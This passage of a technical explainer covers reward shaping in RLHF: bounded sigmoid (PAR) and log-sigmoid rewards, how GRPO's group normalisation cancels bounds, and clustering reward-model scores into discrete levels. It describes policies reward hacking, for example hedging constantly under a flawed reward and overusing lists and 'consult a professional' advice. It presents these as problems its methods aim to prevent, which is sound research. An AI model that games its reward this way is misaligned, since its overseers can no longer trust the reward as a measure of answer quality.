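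where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). By the Bradley-Terry formula, each term is the probability that a reader prefers the policy's answer to that reference answer. Subtracting the reference scores also removes the prompt's arbitrary offset. The default was ten reference answers, but a single one worked about as well.

The curve is steepest when the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts because the policy begins as the reference model. As the policy's score rises above the reference score, each further point adds less reward, and the reward can never exceed 1. Designers use the bound to saturate the reward deliberately where they trust the scorer least.

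Fu and colleagues tested how far the scores can be trusted by comparing the preference rate they imply with the win rate reported by another language model. The two agreed until the implied rate reached about 80 per cent, after which the actual win rate dropped. An implied rate of 80 per cent corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where the slope of the sigmoid is still 64 per cent of its maximum. PAR therefore weakens the incentive to raise the score in the unreliable region but does not remove it. Fu and colleagues describe how quickly the curve should flatten as an open question.

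### The log-sigmoid version

An earlier method takes the logarithm of the same probability. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive it from a definition of the goal. They call an answer good if a reader would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and they want the policy to produce the original model's answers in proportion to

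π_ref(y) · P(y is good)^(1/β)

With a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(u(y)/β). The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of P(y is good), so the reward should be

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

The table compares the two transformations. The slope is the extra reward for a small increase in the score; for the raw score it is always 1.

| Score minus reference | PAR reward | PAR slope | Log-sigmoid reward | Log-sigmoid slope |
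|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −5.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 0.007 |

PAR and the log-sigmoid both flatten above the reference, but only PAR also flattens below it. PAR therefore gives the policy almost no signal for improving a terrible answer, while the log-sigmoid keeps nearly the full slope of the raw score. As a result, the log-sigmoid concentrates training on prompts where the policy still does badly. PAR's lower bound, however, protects the value network from extreme negative rewards.

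The effect is large for high-scoring answers. Suppose readers prefer one answer to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. Few readers would notice the difference between the two answers. With β = 1, the raw scores multiply the odds of the better answer by 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01.

The reference has to suit the task. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of a plain refusal. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the original model and estimated the 85th percentile of its scores. If the reference is too low, the reward saturates while the answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the curve is almost straight and the transformation has little effect.

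They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, at many strengths of the KL penalty. Transforming the reward compresses the scores, which makes the same KL penalty effectively stronger, and comparing policies at equal distance from the original model accounts for this. At every distance, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one, according to two separate evaluators. The policy also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward model overrated.

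Neither part of the transformation improved the results on its own. Subtracting the reference left them unchanged, as expected for a shift that depends only on the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made them worse, because where the reward flattened then depended on each prompt's arbitrary offset.

The logarithm also gives a reason for adding several rewards. If readers judge each quality independently, the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect. For example, one answer might beat the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another 45 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 99 per cent on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same total, but their probabilities of being good on both are 81 and 45 per cent, so the transformed sum is higher for the balanced answer.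 Wang and colleagues also tested the transformed sum with best-of-n sampling, where transforming a single reward could not change which answer is chosen. It beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, so combining the qualities this way helps even without reinforcement learning.

### PAR in training

Fu and colleagues trained four models on Anthropic's helpfulness data with PAR and with raw scores. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the trained model's answer to the one the model gave before reinforcement learning.

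| Base model | PPO, raw scores | PPO, PAR | GRPO, raw scores | GRPO, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | Declines after 10,000 steps | Rises steadily | Largely stable | Largely stable |
| Gemma2 9B | Falls to zero | Stable | Slight late decline | Slight late decline |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Collapses | Stays above 60% | Falls from 68% to 52% | Ends near 62% |
| Qwen3 4B | Rises gradually | Rises gradually | Ends near 84% | Ends near 81% |

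With PPO, PAR prevented every decline. To check the judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers themselves. One preferred the policy's answer 70.0 per cent of the time and the other 71.5 per cent, close to the judge's 68.5 per cent.

PAR's slope is at most a quarter of the raw score's, which makes the KL penalty effectively stronger. This explains part of PAR's benefit, but probably not all of it. In an earlier set of runs, raising the penalty tenfold on raw scores gave about the same measured reward as PAR but a lower win rate. Centred scores without a bound did much worse than PAR.

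PAR mainly helps a model maintain its performance as training continues. Fu and colleagues say that it has a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate, but makes it less important to stop training at the right moment. When they extended training to two epochs, the win rates of two rival methods fell and PAR's did not.

"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF" attributes the stability of training with bounded rewards to their effect on the value network, which has trouble learning from very large rewards. The paper's theorem gives little support for this explanation, because it only limits the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at the paper's discount factor of 0.999. The shaped reward arrives once, at the end of the answer, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25 even without the theorem. The training curves do show a smaller and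 steadier value-network loss with PAR, the paper's shaping method.

Results are mixed under GRPO, which has no value network. PAR reduced the damage for Llama but did not prevent it, and for Qwen3 it ended slightly behind the raw scores. DPO reached about 74 per cent with Llama.

### How group normalisation undoes a bound

Group normalisation is another possible reason for PAR's weaker results with GRPO. Suppose two answers score 5 and 6 points above the reference. PAR converts these scores to 0.9933 and 0.9975, a difference of 0.0042, which should hardly change the policy. But GRPO then divides by the pair's standard deviation, 0.0021, and the advantages become −1 and 1, exactly as with the raw scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also derives that only the order of the rewards matters in a group of two. No increasing transformation can therefore change these advantages,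 except slightly through the small constant added to the standard deviation.

The table assumes a single reference answer. In larger groups, the result depends on the other answers. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that standardising removes only part of the bend in a curve.

| Scores minus reference | Advantages from raw scores | Advantages from PAR |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
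| −1, 0, 5, 6 | −1.15, −0.82, 0.82, 1.15 | −1.33, −0.60, 0.96, 0.97 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.64, 0.05, 0.68, 0.91 |

In the group with two weak answers, PAR works as intended, and the answers scoring 5 and 6 get almost the same advantage. When every answer scores far above the reference, normalisation restores the advantages to full strength. This happens late in training, when the scores are least reliable and the bound matters most. Fu and colleagues' PPO program also normalised advantages, but over a whole batch, which usually includes some prompts with weaker answers that keep the spread wide.

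Limiting the reward therefore does not limit the advantage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows the same problem in agents that earn a small bonus at each step on top of the task reward. Suppose the bonus adds at most 0.01 to an attempt's reward. If half the attempts succeed, the bonus changes an advantage by about 0.02. If all of them fail, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences into the whole training signal. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) notes that dropping the division, or discarding groups in which every attempt failed, can prevent the resulting collapse. For image generators, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the magnified gap between nearly equal scores an "illusory advantage" and blames it for reward hacking.

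The simplest way to preserve a bound is to subtract the group mean and leave out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved the quality and variety of answers when a Bradley-Terry model supplied the rewards, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and exact. Leaving out the division also has risks. Without it, the policy in the tool-calling experiment failed to learn the required format.

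Another option is to normalise first and apply the bound afterwards. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for software agents whose attempts had the same test result. It standardises the scores of these attempts to z and converts them with

sign(z) · tanh(max(|z| − δ, 0)/τ)

which ignores any z between −δ and δ and keeps the rest between −1 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and τ = 1, a z of 0.3 becomes 0 and a z of 1 becomes 0.46. But because standardising comes first, the formula ignores scores near the middle of their group and still acts on differences that are small in absolute terms. To ignore those, the program would have to apply the cut-off before standardising.

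### Separating unequal answers and equal ones

Exactly equal rewards stay equal under any normalisation. This gives discrete rewards an advantage over bounded ones, provided the program can identify which answers deserve the same reward.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose measuring this ability separately. They assume that every answer has a true quality level, which is a whole number, and they treat score gaps of up to ε as ties. For two answers a and b to the same prompt,

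discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better)

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

Most benchmarks for reward models contain only pairs with a clear winner, so they test discriminative ability alone.

The question about a Wimbledon winner in 2019 has several correct answers, because there are singles and doubles champions. The test used six champions and two players who did not win, giving 12 pairs with one right and one wrong answer and 16 pairs of equally good answers. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM put the right answer ahead in 7 of the 12 pairs and tied 3 of the 16. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 put the right answer ahead in 10 of the 12. But it scored Novak Djokovic 18 points above Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and under the Bradley-Terry formula that gap means only one reader in 66 million would prefer "Robert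 Farah".

### Perfect ranking with false differences

A scorer can have perfect discriminative ability and still separate equals. Suppose each score is

r = s · u + d + η

where u is the quality level, s is the distance between levels, d is an offset and η is an error smaller than s/2 in either direction. The error can never lift an answer past one from the next level, so every better answer scores higher. Two answers of the same level still get different scores, because their errors differ.

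Raising the tolerance helps only up to a point. If the error is equally likely to take any value in its range, and ε is expressed as a fraction of s, then for neighbouring levels the discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and the specificity is ε(2 − ε).

| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
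| 0.67 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83% |

No tolerance brings the average above 83 per cent. Rounding each score to the nearest level gives 100 per cent on both measures, because in this case the errors never push a score past the midpoint between levels.

With more realistic errors, discrete rewards reduce discriminative ability. Suppose there are two levels and the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of half the gap between the levels. At zero tolerance, cutting the scores at the midpoint raises specificity from 0 to 73 per cent but lowers discriminative ability from 92 to 71 per cent. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of the two measures always improves. Whether discrete rewards are preferable depends on the task, because the average weights a missed improvement and a false difference equally.

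### Clustering scores into levels

In practice nobody knows where the levels lie. The method of Viswanathan and colleagues estimates them for each group of answers, without retraining the reward model:

1. Score each answer four more times while randomly switching off 2 per cent of the reward model's internal units, a technique called dropout. The spread of the results is an estimate of the score's uncertainty.
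2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen amount Δ, assuming that the errors follow bell curves.
3. Merge answers into clusters so that this probability exceeds a threshold p* for every pair in a cluster.
4. Replace each score with the rank of its cluster.

For the Skywork models, Δ was 10 and p* was 0.8. If each score has an uncertainty of 3 points, two answers scored 5 points apart have an 88 per cent chance of being within Δ, so they can share a cluster. At 8 points apart the chance falls to 68 per cent, so they cannot.

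A gap of 10 should mean that about one reader in 22,000 prefers the lower-scoring answer, so a Δ that large implies Skywork's scores are spread much too far apart. Δ also depends on each reward model's scale, and was 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. The researchers chose these values using 13 hand-written prompts, and anyone who retrains a reward model would have to choose Δ again.

It is unclear whether the dropout step helps. Using between 3 and 12 dropout samples made no difference to Skywork V1, but clustering itself had little effect in that comparison, raising specificity only from 42.4 per cent for the raw scores to about 43.5 per cent. Clustering by score gaps alone would test whether the uncertainty estimates help. Clustering made training about 15 per cent slower.

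### Effects on ranking

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 where prompts can have several correct answers. They treated two scores for a prompt as tied if they differed by no more than 10 per cent of the spread of that prompt's scores. Each cell in the table gives the result in per cent, first for raw scores and then for clustered scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All right answers above all wrong ones |
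|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Specificity rose for every model, and the average of specificity and discriminative ability also rose. The last column reports a stricter test, which a prompt fails if even one wrong answer shares a cluster with a right one. Clustering made these failures much more common. Training is the better test, because a policy can learn despite some of these mistakes.

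### Effects on training

To test whether clustering limits reward hacking, the researchers built a reward with a known flaw. They trained reward models on pairs of answers in which 10 or 20 per cent of the choices rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and the rest rewarded following instructions. With the 20 per cent mixture, a policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge constantly and became worse at following instructions. A policy trained on clustered scores hedged a little more than before and kept its ability to follow instructions. Clipping the extreme scores worked well at 10 per cent but failed badly at 20.

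They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, using four public reward models, two KL penalty strengths and three seeds per setting. The untrained model scored 47.2 on MATH. The table shows average scores after training, with standard deviations.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
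| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

The paper reports 10 clear improvements and no significant losses in 24 comparisons, including those on GSM8K and IFEval, a test of instruction following. The claim of no significant losses is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell by 18 points with Skywork V2 and the strong penalty. That drop was statistically insignificant only because one of the three runs failed, which made the standard deviation very large. The researchers say that the failed policy answered the examples in its prompt instead of the question, a fault that also occurs with raw scores.

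The largest gains came with ArmoRM and GRM, where training on raw scores often left the policy worse than before. With the best reward model, clustering added 0.7 points. Like PAR, clustering does more to keep training from harming the policy than to raise the best result. All these runs used the same base model and algorithm.

### Useful and harmful variance

Razin and colleagues prove theorems linking low reward variance to slow learning, which seems to be a drawback for any method that gives different answers the same reward. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance helps the policy when it reflects differences in quality, but gives the policy something to exploit when the answers are equally good.

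Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often. Two are right and score 4 and 2, and two are wrong and score 1 and −1. The variance of the scores is 3.25. The useful part, 2.25, comes from the difference between the average right answer and the average wrong one. The harmful part, 1, comes from differences among the right answers and among the wrong ones. Once the policy gives only the two right answers, the useful part is zero and the harmful part is still 1. GRPO then gives the answers that score 4 an advantage of 1, and the policy moves towards whatever feature raised their score. With discrete rewards, all right answers would get the same score, so their advantages would be zero and this training would stop.

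This explains how a reward model can have high variance and still train a policy poorly. It also makes total variance an unreliable sign of progress, because the harmful share grows as the policy improves. Measuring the two parts separately requires some answers of known quality.

### If quality has no levels

The argument assumes that quality has a finite number of levels. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people can perceive only limited differences between answers, and that some answers are as good or as bad as possible. This is reasonable for factual questions. If a question asks for the name of a Wimbledon champion, for example, every champion is an equally correct answer.

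The case for discrete rewards is less convincing for essays or long computer programs. A reader may see no difference between drafts A and B, or between B and C, and still clearly prefer C to A. Small improvements can add up to a large one, but a reward that gives neighbouring drafts the same score does not encourage any of the steps.

Clustering also needs a cutoff between scores it merges and scores it separates. Suppose three answers score 0, 5 and 12, with little uncertainty and a Δ of 10. The program merges the answers that score 0 and 5, and the gap of 7 between 5 and 12 becomes a full level. If the group contains only the answers that score 5 and 12, the program merges them and that gap disappears. Whether the policy learns to prefer one answer to another can therefore depend on a third.

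When quality is continuous, discrete rewards lose the most information at the top of the quality range. If all of a policy's answers fall in the highest cluster, the policy gets no signal, even if the answers could be much better. A smaller Δ would restore the signal, but this would help only if the reward model could rank answers of that quality correctly.
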